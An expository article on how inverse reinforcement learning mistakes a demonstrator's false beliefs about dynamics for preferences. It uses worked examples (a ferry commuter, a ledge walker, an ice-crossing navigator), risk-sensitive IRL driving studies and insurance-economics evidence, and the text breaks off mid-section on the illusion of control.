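# How inverse reinforcement learning mistakes false beliefs about dynamics for preferences

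## What a reward learner assumes about the demonstrator's beliefs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing an agent might do, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead starts from recorded behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000. In their survey of the two fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that economists had already spent more than a decade on nearly the same problem, which they called dynamic discrete choice. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers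 fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn which routes travellers prefer.

A reward learner, or learner, is an algorithm that infers a reward from the behaviour of a demonstrator, which can be a person, an animal or a simulated agent. Demonstrators act on what they believe their actions will do, and sometimes they are wrong. For example, a driver who skids on an icy road did not want to skid. Most reward learners assume that the demonstrator knows how actions change the world, so they attribute behaviour caused by a false belief to a preference.

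### A commuter, a bridge and a ferry

A commuter needs to cross a river to get to the office, where starting work earns 10 points and ends the task. Walking over the bridge always leads to the office, but the effort loses the commuter 1 point. Taking the ferry loses no points. Nine times in ten it docks at the office, and one time in ten the current carries it to a landing downstream, where the commuter loses 3 points walking through mud to the office.

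Researchers describe a task like this as a Markov decision process. It has states (the riverbank, the downstream landing, the office) and actions (bridge or ferry on the bank, and a single action in every other state). Its true dynamics, P(s′|s,a), give the actual probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The reward function r(s,a) gives the points: −1 for the bridge, 0 for the ferry, −3 for the muddy walk, and 10 for starting work. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight; with γ = 0.9, a point one step away counts for 0.9 of a point now. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that the demonstrator takes each action in each state.

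The value of a state is the expected total of discounted future rewards from it. The office has a value of 10, and the downstream landing has a value of −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6. From the riverbank, taking the bridge is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and taking the ferry is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6) = 8.64, so the ferry is slightly better.

### Noisy choice

A commuter who always took the better bet would take the ferry every day. Such a record tells a learner very little. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a constant reward makes every action optimal, and so it "explains" any behaviour at all. Real people also vary from one day to the next. Many reward learners therefore assume a soft-optimal demonstrator, who chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected total reward. Write Q(s,a) for that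 total, V(s) for the value of a state, and E_P V(s′) for the expected value of the next state under the dynamics P. Three equations then describe the demonstrator:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E_P V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) )

The first two are the soft Bellman equations. They define each value in terms of the values one step later, and they have exactly one solution for a given reward and dynamics. They are called "soft" because the second equation uses a smoothed maximum instead of the plain one. On the riverbank, the smoothed maximum is 9.06, slightly more than the better action's value of 8.64. Machine learning researchers usually interpret the difference as a bonus for varied behaviour, while economists interpret it as the effect of daily whims that the commuter feels but the observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust show that both interpretations lead to the same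 choice formula, under which the commuter takes the ferry on 65% of days and the bridge on 35%.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists maximal causal entropy as one of the three standard models of behaviour in IRL. The others are perfect optimality and Boltzmann rationality, which applies the same exponential rule to ordinary values instead of soft ones.

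### Where the true dynamics enter

The learner has to work through these equations backwards. It can estimate π by counting how often the commuter takes each route. To get from π to r, it also needs to know where the commuter expected each route to lead. The records don't include those expectations, but they do include where the ferry actually went. Cao and colleagues therefore estimate the dynamics by counting too, using the share of times that action a in state s led to s′. With enough records, these estimates converge to the true dynamics, even if the demonstrator believed something different.

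Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) write in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that prior work assumes the dynamics in the soft Bellman equation are those of the real world and fits only the reward. Maximum causal entropy IRL, a widely used algorithm from 2010, uses the true dynamics P twice in every round. The algorithm guesses a weight for each feature of the task, such as effort or mud, and solves the soft Bellman equations under P to find how a planner with those weights would behave. It then calculates, again under P, how often that planner would encounter each feature, and adjusts the weights until these counts match the demonstrator's. Some newer "model-free" methods never write P down and learn directly from recorded transitions. Those transitions are still draws from P, and Rawat and Rust note that these methods make the same assumption implicitly.

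Economists use the term rational expectations for the assumption that people's beliefs about probabilities match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe it as a "strong identifying assumption", and their count of unknowns shows why researchers rely on it. A task with ten states and four actions gives 30 free choice probabilities to observe, but there are 431 unknown numbers for the rewards, the discount factor and the beliefs. Beliefs account for 400 of these, and rational expectations removes all 400. The assumption may be roughly true for someone who has taken the same ferry for twenty years, but Rawat and Rust think it may be dubious in general. They add that little work exists on distinguishing an inability to plan well from mistaken beliefs.

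### The belief distortion, step by step

Now suppose the commuter thinks the ferry goes astray half the time. The commuter's probabilities are the believed dynamics, P_b, and the values that follow from them are V_b. Under V_b, the bridge is still worth 8, but the ferry is worth only 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6) = 7.2, so the commuter takes the ferry on 31% of days instead of 65%. Reddy and colleagues call people "misguided" users when their choices are near-optimal given what they believe but suboptimal in the real world, and state that standard IRL learns incorrect rewards from them.

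The size of the error follows from comparing two versions of the first soft Bellman equation. The commuter plans with the true reward and the believed dynamics, where E_b stands for an expectation under P_b:

Q_b(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E_b V_b(s′)

The learner looks for some reward r_L that explains the same choices under the true dynamics:

Q_L(s,a) = r_L(s,a) + γ E_P V_L(s′)

Choice probabilities depend only on the totals Q. The learner therefore reproduces the behaviour exactly if its totals equal the commuter's, and equal totals mean equal values, so V_L = V_b. Put Q_b and V_b into the learner's equation and solve for the reward:

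r_L(s,a) = Q_b(s,a) − γ E_P V_b(s′)

Replacing Q_b with the commuter's own equation gives the result:

r_L(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ ( E_b V_b(s′) − E_P V_b(s′) )

The second term, the belief distortion, is the discounted difference between the value the demonstrator expects the next state to have and its true average value, both measured with the demonstrator's own values. For the ferry, the commuter expects a next state worth 8, while the true average is 9.6, so the distortion is 0.9 × (8 − 9.6) = −1.44. The commuter's own reward puts no penalty on the ferry, but the learner infers a penalty of 1.44. Because the soft Bellman equations have only one solution, planning with r_L and the true dynamics gives the same totals as the commuter's.

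*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) proves the same identity for a different purpose: reusing old solutions, for instance by letting an agent practise where experiments are safe. Its theorem gives the adjusted reward under which a policy from one environment stays optimal in another. The paper isn't about false beliefs, but if the first environment is the one the demonstrator believes in and the second is the real one, the adjusted reward is r_L.

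### The other exact fits

Many other rewards fit the commuter's behaviour equally well, and they differ from r_L by potential shaping. Shaping assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γ E_P Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each action. What is added on entering a state is subtracted on leaving it, so no route gains on any other. Adamczyk and colleagues show that shaping leaves soft-optimal behaviour unchanged and that, under fixed dynamics, no other change to the reward does.

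For the second half of that claim they rely on a theorem of Cao and colleagues, which is useful in its own right. Take any policy that gives every action some chance, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward then makes the policy soft-optimal with v as its values:

log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E_P v(s′)

Setting v equal to V_b recovers r_L. Setting v to zero leaves only log π, which gives the commuter a reward of −0.37 for the bridge, −1.17 for the ferry and zero for everything else. This reward fits the data perfectly, even though it assigns the office a reward of zero. Rawat and Rust mention it as a warning that a perfect fit can mean very little.

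If the reward may depend on the state an action leads to, the learner can also shift reward between the possible next states as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and Abate call this S′-redistribution. The penalty of 1.44 on every ferry trip could just as well be a penalty of 14.4 on the one trip in ten that goes astray.

The commuter's true reward is not among these fits. Under the true dynamics, it predicts that the commuter takes the ferry on 65% of days, but the recorded figure is 31%. This problem differs from the well-known ambiguity of IRL, in which the demonstrator's beliefs are accurate, the true reward is always one of the exact fits, and the difficulty is picking it out. False beliefs usually exclude the true reward from the fits, so a better rule for choosing among them cannot recover it.

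### Aversions, attractions and errors that leave no trace

When the demonstrator misjudges a single event with one good and one bad outcome, the distortion is minus the product of the discount factor, the amount by which the demonstrator overestimates the chance of the bad outcome, and the gap in value between the two outcomes. For the ferry, this gives a penalty of 0.9 × 0.4 × 4 = 1.44, as before. A demonstrator who overestimates a danger therefore appears to have an aversion, because the learned reward includes a penalty that the demonstrator does not feel.

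Optimism produces the opposite error. A commuter who is sure that the ferry never goes astray takes it on 73% of days, and the learner assigns the ferry a bonus of 0.36, as if the commuter enjoyed boats. If the learner attaches such a bonus to a place, that place becomes a spurious goal, which the learned reward favours although the demonstrator has no wish to be there. Another commuter may expect the ferry to dock at the north door of the office when it actually docks at an equally convenient south door. This false belief has no effect on the learned reward because the two outcomes have the same value and the gap is therefore zero.

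The values in the formula are the demonstrator's, though. If the commuter confuses two places but rates them equally, the confusion does not affect r_L, even when one place is much worse. The distortion in r_L is also local. It is zero for every action whose consequences the demonstrator judges correctly, including actions that look odd because the demonstrator fears something later in the journey. If the commuter leaves home on the road to the bridge for fear of the ferry, r_L still assigns the whole penalty to taking the ferry and none to the choice of road at home.

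That tidy result depends on the learner having a separate number for every action in every state. Most learners use a narrower reward class, the set of reward functions they may choose from, such as one number per state or weights on a few features. The distortion then falls on whichever numbers the learner can adjust. Suppose the learner has every other number right and may adjust only the penalty for the muddy walk. To lower predicted ferry use to 31% of days, it must raise that penalty from 3 to 19. If it may adjust only the reward for reaching the office, it must raise that from 10 to 170, because a commuter who is desperate to be at work will not risk even a short delay. So one false belief about a ferry can show up as a dislike of boats, an intense dislike of mud or an extreme desire to be at work, depending on which number the learner was free to change. All three rewards fit the behavior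 exactly, and potential shaping connects them. For example, a potential of 16 on the downstream landing and zero elsewhere turns the ferry penalty into the mud penalty.

One adjustable number is enough for a perfect fit in a task this small. In a larger task, a few weights will usually fit only approximately, and the distortion spreads across the features that tend to occur near whatever the demonstrator misjudges.

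### Why the error can go unnoticed

The usual check on a learned reward is to plan with it and compare the resulting behavior with the demonstrator's. That check cannot detect the error here, because a planner with r_L and the true dynamics reproduces the commuter's mistake. It takes the ferry on 31% of days, exactly as the commuter does, and will match next month's trips as well as last month's. This is harmless if the aim is only to imitate the commuter. To help the commuter, a navigation app would have to recommend the ferry more often than the commuter takes it, and an app that planned with r_L would not do so.

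Problems arise when something changes. The table gives the share of days on which a soft-optimal planner that uses the true odds takes the ferry, under the true reward and two of the exact fits.

| How often the ferry goes astray | True reward | Charge of 1.44 on the ferry | Muddy walk costs 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trip in 10, as in the records | 65% | 31% | 31% |
| Never | 73% | 39% | 73% |
| 1 trip in 2 | 31% | 10% | 0.03% |

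If the commuter finds out the real odds and nothing else changes, the first row applies, so the commuter moves to 65% while both learned rewards still predict 31%. If the operator fits a stronger engine and the commuter knows about it, one learned reward is badly off and the second happens to be right, but in a season of floods the second is wildly wrong. The original records give no reason to prefer either reward. Rawat and Rust point out that rewards which agree perfectly under one set of dynamics stop agreeing under another, as when a self-driving car learns its reward from city traffic and then fails in the countryside. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen even when the dynamics change only slightly. Both points hold even when the demonstrator's beliefs are perfectly accurate, and false beliefs add further error.

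A standard remedy for this ambiguity is to observe demonstrators with the same reward in two environments. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ sufficiently, at most one reward fits both records, up to an added constant. The proof assumes that each demonstrator plans with the true transition probabilities of its environment. Suppose our commuter believes all year round that the ferry goes astray one time in two, and the learner has records from a calm season, when the true figure is one in ten, and from a flood season, when it is one in two. The commuter takes the ferry on 31% of days in both seasons. A learner that assumes accurate beliefs infers that the commuter does not care how often the ferry goes astray. With the office fixed at 10 and the bridge at −1, the only reward that fits both seasons makes the downstream landing exactly as good as the office. It assigns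 −1.8 to the ferry and +1 to the muddy walk, whose true reward is −3.

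## A walker who overestimates the chance of falling

A walker wants to reach a mountain hut, which is worth 10 points. The walker loses 4 points for effort on a safe road to the hut and only 1 on a ledge path, but may fall from the ledge, which loses 50 points and ends the trip. The true chance of falling is 1%, but the walker believes it is 10%. For simplicity, let γ = 1, so later points count in full.

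The road is worth −4 + 10 = 6, and the ledge is truly worth −1 + 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 8.4. But the walker believes the chance of falling is 10% rather than 1%, values the ledge at −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 3, and so takes the road. A soft-optimal walker, whose choices include some noise, takes the road on 95% of trips with this belief and would take it on 8% with the correct one.

The walker overestimates the chance of falling off the ledge by 9 percentage points, a smaller error than the commuter's 40-point error about the ferry. The walker's error still distorts the learned reward more, because the two outcomes on the ledge are 60 points apart, while those of the ferry trip were 4 apart.

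### Two rewards that fit the same walks

A learner that uses the true 1% chance of falling must account for the walker avoiding a path that it calculates to be 2.4 points better. Suppose the learner can add a penalty to any place and has every other number right. To reproduce the walker's choices, it must lower the ledge's value from 8.4 to 3, so it infers an extra penalty of 5.4 for being on the ledge. The distortion formula gives the same figure. The walker overestimates the risk by 0.09 and the gap between arriving and falling is 60, so the penalty is 0.09 × 60 = 5.4. This penalty is an apparent aversion, because a reader of the learned reward would conclude that the walker hates heights, although the walker is indifferent to the ledge itself.

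Suppose the reward class has no term for the ledge and the learner can adjust only the penalty for a fall, F. Then F must satisfy −1 + 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × F = 3, which gives F = 590 instead of 50. The walker's choice depends on the believed chance of falling multiplied by the gap in reward between success and a fall, which for the walker is 10% × 60 = 6. A learner that assumes a 1% chance needs a gap of 600 to get the same product.

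In general, the learner multiplies the gap by the ratio of the believed probability to the true one, so a small error about a very rare event can have a large effect. If the true chance of a fall were 1 in 10,000 and the walker believed it was 1 in 100, the belief would be off by less than one percentage point, but the learner would make the gap a hundred times too large.

The exact figures of 5.4 and 590 depend on the noise in the walker's choices. If the walker never steps on the ledge, the learner can conclude only that the ledge penalty is at least 2.4 or that the penalty for falling is at least 290, and both ranges exclude the true values.

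### What an assistant would give up

Suppose a route-planning app uses the true odds of falling and the learned reward. Under the walker's real reward, avoiding a 1% risk of falling is worth 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 points. The learned reward sets the penalty for a fall at 590, so avoiding the same risk is worth about 6 points. The app will therefore recommend any detour with a penalty smaller than that, on a trip whose purpose is worth 10. It will also apply the inflated penalty to wet steps, footbridges and icy pavements, including those where the walker judges the danger correctly.

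The ledge penalty of 5.4 does less harm elsewhere, since it applies only to the ledge. But the penalty remains even when the danger is gone. If the park puts up a railing that makes falls impossible, the ledge is worth 9 to the walker, but the app still scores it at 3.6 and keeps recommending the road.

### A walker who knows the odds and is cautious

So far the walker has been risk-neutral, which means weighing every outcome by its probability and taking the average. Many people don't choose like that, and a common alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over only the worst cases. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, define it for an uncertain cost Z and a level α between 0 and 1:

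CVaR_α(Z) = E[ Z | Z ≥ v ]

Here v is the threshold that the cost exceeds with probability α. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, while a smaller α limits the average to worse cases. The formula is for continuous costs. With only a few possible outcomes, as on the ledge, CVaR averages the worst outcomes, taken in order until their probabilities add up to α.

A second walker knows that the true risk is 1% but cares only about the worst 10% of outcomes. In 100 trips along the ledge, the worst ten consist of one fall and nine safe arrivals. Their average is (−50 + 9 × 10)/10 = 4, and subtracting the effort leaves 3. The road is always worth 6. The first walker assigns the same values to the ledge and the road, so the two walkers make the same choices, with the same noise. They would still do so if the hut were worth more or a fall were less bad, as long as falling remained worse than arriving.

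The match follows from a general property of CVaR. The average cost over the worst share α of outcomes equals the expected cost over all outcomes under the most pessimistic probabilities obtainable by multiplying each true probability by at most 1/α. With α = 10%, a 1% risk counts as 10%. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) prove a version for tasks with many steps, in which minimising CVaR is equivalent to minimising the expected cost under the worst modelling errors that a fixed error budget allows. A cautious demonstrator with accurate beliefs can therefore behave exactly like a risk-neutral demonstrator with pessimistic beliefs.

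An assistant ought to treat the two walkers differently, because the mistaken walker would be glad to learn the real odds and take the ledge, while the cautious one already knows the odds and has a reason to refuse.

### The observation that would tell them apart

The simplest test is to put up a sign with the true odds of falling. The mistaken walker moves to the ledge, which is now worth 8.4, and the cautious walker stays on the road. The table also includes two people for whom the learner's misreadings would be true, and two other changes to the path. Each number is that person's value for the ledge. The road is always worth 6, so a number above 6 means the person usually takes the ledge.

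| Walker | As recorded | Sign states the 1% risk | Net takes 40 points off the cost of a fall | Railing prevents all falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the risk is 10% | 3 | 8.4 | 7 | 9 |
| Knows the risk, judges by the worst 10% | 3 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Knows the risk, loses 590 in a fall | 3 | 3 | 3.4 | 9 |
| Knows the risk, dislikes the ledge by 5.4 | 3 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

The mistaken walker and the cautious one both give a fall ten times its proper weight, so they value the net equally and it can't be used to tell them apart. It can be used to distinguish them from someone who really would lose 590, for whom 40 points make little difference. Only the sign can identify the false belief, and only if the walker believes the sign.

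Where nobody can put up a sign, the learner could watch the walker face another risk with known odds, such as a bet with its odds printed on the ticket. Suppose the bet wins 1 point 99 times in 100 and loses 50 points once. The mistaken walker usually accepts because the bet gains 0.49 points on average, but the cautious walker usually refuses because it loses an average of 4.1 points over the worst 10 cases in 100.

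### Learning a driver's attitude to risk

A standard learner can describe caution only as part of the reward. Risk-sensitive IRL gives it a second thing to adjust. In 2017 Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, proposed inferring the demonstrator's attitude to risk together with the costs. They assume that the demonstrator minimises a coherent risk measure, a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number and obeys four axioms:

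- A plan that costs no more than another in every case never counts as riskier.
- Adding a fixed cost raises the number by that amount.
- Doubling every cost doubles the number.
- Two uncertain costs together never count for more than the sum of the two taken separately.

CVaR obeys all four. A theorem from mathematical finance shows that every rule that does so amounts to taking the worst expected cost over some set of probability distributions, which Majumdar and colleagues call the risk envelope. A demonstrator is risk-neutral if the envelope contains only the true distribution, and prepares for the worst possible outcome, however unlikely, if it contains every possible distribution.

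The basic algorithm starts with the largest possible envelope. Each observed action would be optimal under some sets of probabilities but not others, so the algorithm solves a linear program to remove a region that the action rules out. In a simulated problem with three possible disturbances, the remaining region settled close to the true envelope after about 20 decisions.

When the costs are unknown as well, the equations contain only products of a cost weight and a probability. The same ambiguity arises with the walker, whose choice is explained equally well by 10% × 60 and 1% × 600. Singh and colleagues separate the two factors by assuming that each feature of the task has the same weight in every outcome. Since the probabilities sum to one, adding up a feature's products across all outcomes gives its weight. This can work for a feature like the distance to another car, which matters in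 every outcome, but not for the cost of a fall, which appears in only one.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on ten people playing a driving game with a joystick. Each participant had to follow an erratic leader car as closely as possible and faced a penalty for overtaking it. Every two seconds the leader picked one of five manoeuvres at random. Participants were told what the manoeuvres were but not how probable each was. One participant dropped well back before each new manoeuvre and then closed in again, while another stayed close behind throughout. For the driver who dropped back, the inferred envelope lay almost entirely among distributions that make a slowdown likely, although the true chance of one was 2.5%.

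After fitting the model to a minute of driving, the researchers used it to predict the next minute. For eight of the ten participants, it predicted the gap between the cars up to 30% better than a risk-neutral model that used the true odds. For one participant, the algorithm had ruled out almost nothing, and the fitted model's error was twice that of the risk-neutral model.

Singh and colleagues repeated the study in a commercial driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Again there were ten participants, and nobody told them the odds, which were 30% each for braking, accelerating and carrying on, and 10% for changing lanes. The improved model planned two manoeuvres ahead and fitted the cost weights and the envelope together. It reduced the error in the predicted following distance for all ten participants, by 2.6% to 22%. The largest gain was for a driver who stayed about six car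 lengths back. This driver's inferred probabilities for braking ranged from 0.5 to 0.85, while the true probability was 0.3. The two models did about equally well for a driver who stayed about three car lengths back and whom the researchers classed as risk-neutral.

The fitted cost weights also show the effect of making a learner use the true odds. One participant often braked in advance, which the risk-sensitive model represented as a response to uncertainty about when the leader would accelerate. For this participant, the weight for getting too close was 0.19 in the risk-neutral model, against 0.07 in the risk-sensitive model, and the weight for falling behind was 0.23, against 0.64. The risk-neutral model thus represented an attitude to uncertain events as a stronger dislike of being close, much as the walker's learner inflates the cost of a fall. The six-car-lengths driver doesn't fit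 this pattern. For that driver, the weight for getting too close was about half as large in the risk-neutral model as in the risk-sensitive one, and the other main weights hardly differed.

Neither experiment shows whether the cautious drivers disliked risk or had the odds wrong. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have formed their own estimate of the odds during practice. In the joystick version, practice with the erratic leader lasted one minute, or 30 manoeuvres. At a true rate of 2.5%, there is a 47% chance of seeing no slowdown in that minute, so a participant could easily have come away with a poor estimate. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that their most cautious driver dropped back even further than the fitted model predicted because the driver had rarely met the slow setting and may have overestimated how slow it was. Telling half the participants the odds would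 have helped to distinguish these explanations.

The distinction may not matter much for prediction. An autonomous car predicting whether the driver behind will brake can use the envelope whichever explanation is right. The distinction matters once a machine acts on the driver's behalf, because the machine must then either respect the inflated probability of 0.5 to 0.85 or correct it.

Other researchers have modelled and learned people's attitudes to risk in different ways. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses value functions from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and give small probabilities too much weight. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) learns about risk aversion by questioning the demonstrator. In *Risk-Aware Preference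 Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026), simulated teachers express preferences about how a robot should move among pedestrians. Some teachers maximise expected utility and others follow prospect theory. The learner recovers a better reward when its model of choice matches the teacher's, but the experimenters built the teachers and knew which kind each one was. A real person who overweights a known probability can behave the same way as one who overestimates an unknown probability.

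### Evidence from insurance

Economists face the same problem when they estimate risk aversion from insurance purchases. They see which policy someone bought and what claims followed, and they usually assume that the buyer understood the policy and the risk. The evidence below shows how measuring people's beliefs, instead of assuming them, affects estimates of their preferences. It concerns one-off choices, such as picking a health plan or adding a warranty at the till, so it isn't evidence about IRL, which works with sequences of actions.

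Handel and Kolstad (2015), in *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, studied employees of a large firm who chose between two health plans. One was comprehensive and expensive. The other had lower premiums and a high deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurance contributes. Both covered the same doctors and treatments. Many employees picked the comprehensive plan even though the cheaper one would have saved them a lot of money on average with little extra downside, a choice that looks like strong risk aversion.

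The researchers surveyed a random sample of 4,500 of the firm's more than 50,000 employees soon after they chose a plan, and linked each person's answers to their plan and medical claims. About 20% wrongly believed that the comprehensive plan gave access to more doctors and treatments, and another 30% weren't sure. In the 2013 working-paper version, Handel and Kolstad estimate that an employee with the false belief gave up $2,267 more by choosing the comprehensive plan than a correctly informed employee did.

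They express risk aversion using a coin toss that either wins $1,000 or loses some smaller amount. A risk-neutral person would accept any loss up to $1,000. The table gives each model's estimate of the loss at which the average employee becomes indifferent to the bet.

| What the model includes | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|
| Choices and claims only | $367 |
| Also the tendency to keep last year's plan | $812 |
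| Also what people knew about the plans and the hassle they expected | $913 |
| As above, with the survey answers combined into one index | $924 |

The largest increase, from $367 to $812, comes from inertia rather than false beliefs. The survey answers account for the increase from $812 to $913, which removes more than half of the remaining risk aversion. Some of that reduction is due to expected paperwork and other hassle, so misinformation doesn't explain all of it.

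The difference was large enough to affect a decision like the firm's later withdrawal of the comprehensive plan. Handel and Kolstad estimate that the extra financial risk from such a change costs the average employee $62 if the model includes the survey answers, and $148 if it includes inertia alone. The smaller figure makes the change easier to justify. They also warn that the bias could go the other way in another setting. If people had been misinformed in favour of the cheap plan, ignoring this would have made them seem more willing to take risks than they were.

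Extended warranties are closer to the walker's case because the false belief is about the probability of an accident. In *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes*, Abito and Salant (2018) used purchases from a large American electronics retailer between 1998 and 2004. About one television buyer in four added a warranty, paying at least $90 on average to insure against a 7% chance of losing at most $400, which is an expected loss of at most $28. To find out why people paid so much, Abito and Salant compared televisions with the same failure rate but different repair costs. If buyers exaggerate the chance of failure, the price they will pay rises roughly in proportion to the repair cost, whereas if they are averse to risk, it rises faster. The net on the ledge similarly changes the size of the loss but not its probability. Abito and Salant estimated that buyers treated a 5%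 chance of failure as 13%, and that ordinary risk aversion played an insignificant part.

Purchase records alone could not show whether buyers misjudged the odds or knew them and gave them too much weight, so Abito and Salant ran an experiment equivalent to putting up the sign. They randomly divided about 1,000 people into three groups and told one group the true failure rate, roughly 5%, before asking everyone what they would pay for a warranty. People in the other two groups put the failure rate at about 14% on average. The median informed person would pay about half as much as the median uninformed person. In a further experiment, 900 people learned the true rate and then priced warranties for televisions with different repair costs. Most showed little or no distortion of the probability and no risk aversion.

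As with the walker, a learner that assumed people knew the true 5% chance of a breakdown, when they believed it was 14%, would infer a loss from a broken television 2.8 times too large. If the false belief fully explained what people would pay for the warranty, correcting it should cut that price by nearly two thirds. The median price fell by about half, though the comparison is rough because the 14% is an average. Some people may not have fully believed the corrected figure, or may have had another reason to want the warranty.

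*How do people value extended warranties?* reports two field surveys in which respondents greatly overestimated both the chance and the cost of a breakdown, but these errors did not fully explain their willingness to buy. Their decisions seemed to depend on how bad a breakdown would be rather than how likely it was, and the best predictor of a purchase was the peace of mind they expected from it. A walker like that would ignore the sign and might feel better on the road. Some of the penalty that a learner assigns to the ledge would then be a genuine preference.

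Researchers can sometimes separate people's attitudes to risk from the risks they think they face without a survey or an experiment. *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences Using Choice from Insurance Menus* (Ericson, Kircher and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this using only people's choices among insurance plans. The method needs variation in the plans on offer, and it does not assume that people's beliefs are accurate.

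## A navigator who underestimates the chance of slipping

The walker avoided a path that was safer than it seemed. A navigator who underestimates a danger makes the opposite mistake. Suppose the navigator can stop at a hut on the near shore of a frozen lake, which is worth 1 point for certain, or try to cross to a village on the far side, which is worth 3. A navigator who slips while crossing falls through the ice and gets 0. The true chance of reaching the village is 0.3, but the navigator believes it is 0.8. As with the walker, γ = 1.

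Setting out is actually worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, slightly less than stopping, but the navigator believes it is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. A soft-optimal navigator with this belief sets out on 80% of trips, compared with 48% if its belief were correct.

A learner that uses the true 30% chance of arriving, and can adjust only the village's reward G, must satisfy 0.3 × G = 2.4, so it infers that the village is worth 8. An assistant that plans with this reward also values the crossing at 2.4, so it repeats the bad gamble. Each attempt loses the navigator only 0.1 points on average compared with stopping, but the loss grows as the ice gets worse. Under the navigator's real reward, crossing makes sense only if the chance of arriving is above 1 in 3, but the assistant recommends it whenever the chance is above 1 in 8. At a chance of 15%, for example, the assistant values the crossing at 1.2, when it is really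 worth 0.45.

If the learner may adjust some other number, it tells a different story about the same trips.

| What the learner may adjust | True value | Learned value | How a reader would interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the village | 3 | 8 | Desperate to reach the village |
| Setting out on the ice | 0 | 1.5 | Enjoys the ice |
| Falling through the ice | 0 | 2.14 | Would rather fall in than stop at the hut |
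| Stopping at the hut | 1 | −0.5 | Dislikes the hut |

The second row is the belief distortion, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It makes the ice a spurious goal.

Optimism can inflate a goal only so far, because the inflation is again the ratio of the believed chance to the true one, and the believed chance cannot exceed 1. If nine crossings in ten succeeded, even a navigator who was certain of success would make the village look only 11% better than it is. When accidents are rare, the more serious error is in the penalty. Suppose the walker's risk of falling from the ledge was 10%, but the walker believed it was 1%. A learner free to adjust only the reward for falling would shrink the gap between arriving and falling from 60 points to 6. It would then estimate the reward for falling as +4 points, when the true value is −50.

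### Three grids with lava

A navigator can believe the chance of arriving is 0.8 when it is really 0.3 without being wildly wrong about any single step. If the crossing takes three steps and any slip is fatal, a 30% chance of slipping on each step leaves a 34% chance of arriving. A navigator who thinks the chance of slipping on each step is 7% expects to arrive 80% of the time.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, simulated demonstrators with this kind of belief. Their grids measure 8 squares by 4 and contain walls, lava, a goal worth 3 and a waypoint worth 1. A demonstrator who enters the lava or the waypoint stays there, and one in the lava earns nothing more. On 30% of moves, the demonstrator travels in a direction other than the one chosen. The three layouts, A, B and C, differ in where the waypoint is.

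With a discount factor of 0.98, a planner with accurate beliefs already prefers the goal to the nearer waypoint. Hong and colleagues then made the demonstrator underestimate the chance of an unintended move, which stayed at 30%. The more confident demonstrators headed for the goal more consistently, even when the waypoint was much closer and safe to reach.

The learner assumed a soft-optimal demonstrator who knew about the 30% chance of slipping. It was given the correct rewards for the waypoint and the lava and had to infer only the goal's value. The researchers calculated exactly how often each demonstrator would visit each square, so none of the error comes from sampling too few trips.

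The squared error in the goal's value grew with the error in the belief. It grew fastest in layout A, where the demonstrator's behaviour also diverged fastest from an accurate planner's. The size of a false belief therefore doesn't predict the reward error well by itself, and Hong and colleagues found that the change in behaviour predicts it better. The reward error rose less than proportionally as behaviour diverged, which is consistent with an upper bound they prove under certain conditions.

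The range of possible answers may have helped flatten that curve. The learner could choose only among 64 goal values between 1 and 4, so with a true value of 3, it could overshoot by at most 1, however confident the demonstrator was. Under the same limit, a learner watching the navigator on the ice would return 4 instead of 8. It would then predict a crossing on 55% of trips when the recorded rate is 80%, and this poor fit would at least be a warning. The experiment shows that the error grows with the false belief, but not how large it would become without the limit.

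Hong and colleagues ran the same test on myopia, in which the demonstrator gives later rewards too little weight, and found a similar relationship. But the myopic demonstrators preferred the nearby waypoint, which lowers the learned value of the goal. The learner could underestimate that value by up to 2 points but overestimate it by only 1, so the sizes of the two errors are not directly comparable.

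### Illusion of control and wishful thinking

Psychologists use the term illusion of control for people's tendency to overestimate their influence over chance events. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, turn this and several other biases into changes to the Bellman equation, which for a perfectly rational planner is:

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) ( r(s,a,s′) + γ V(s′) )

For the illusion of control, they replace P with a sharpened version of itself:

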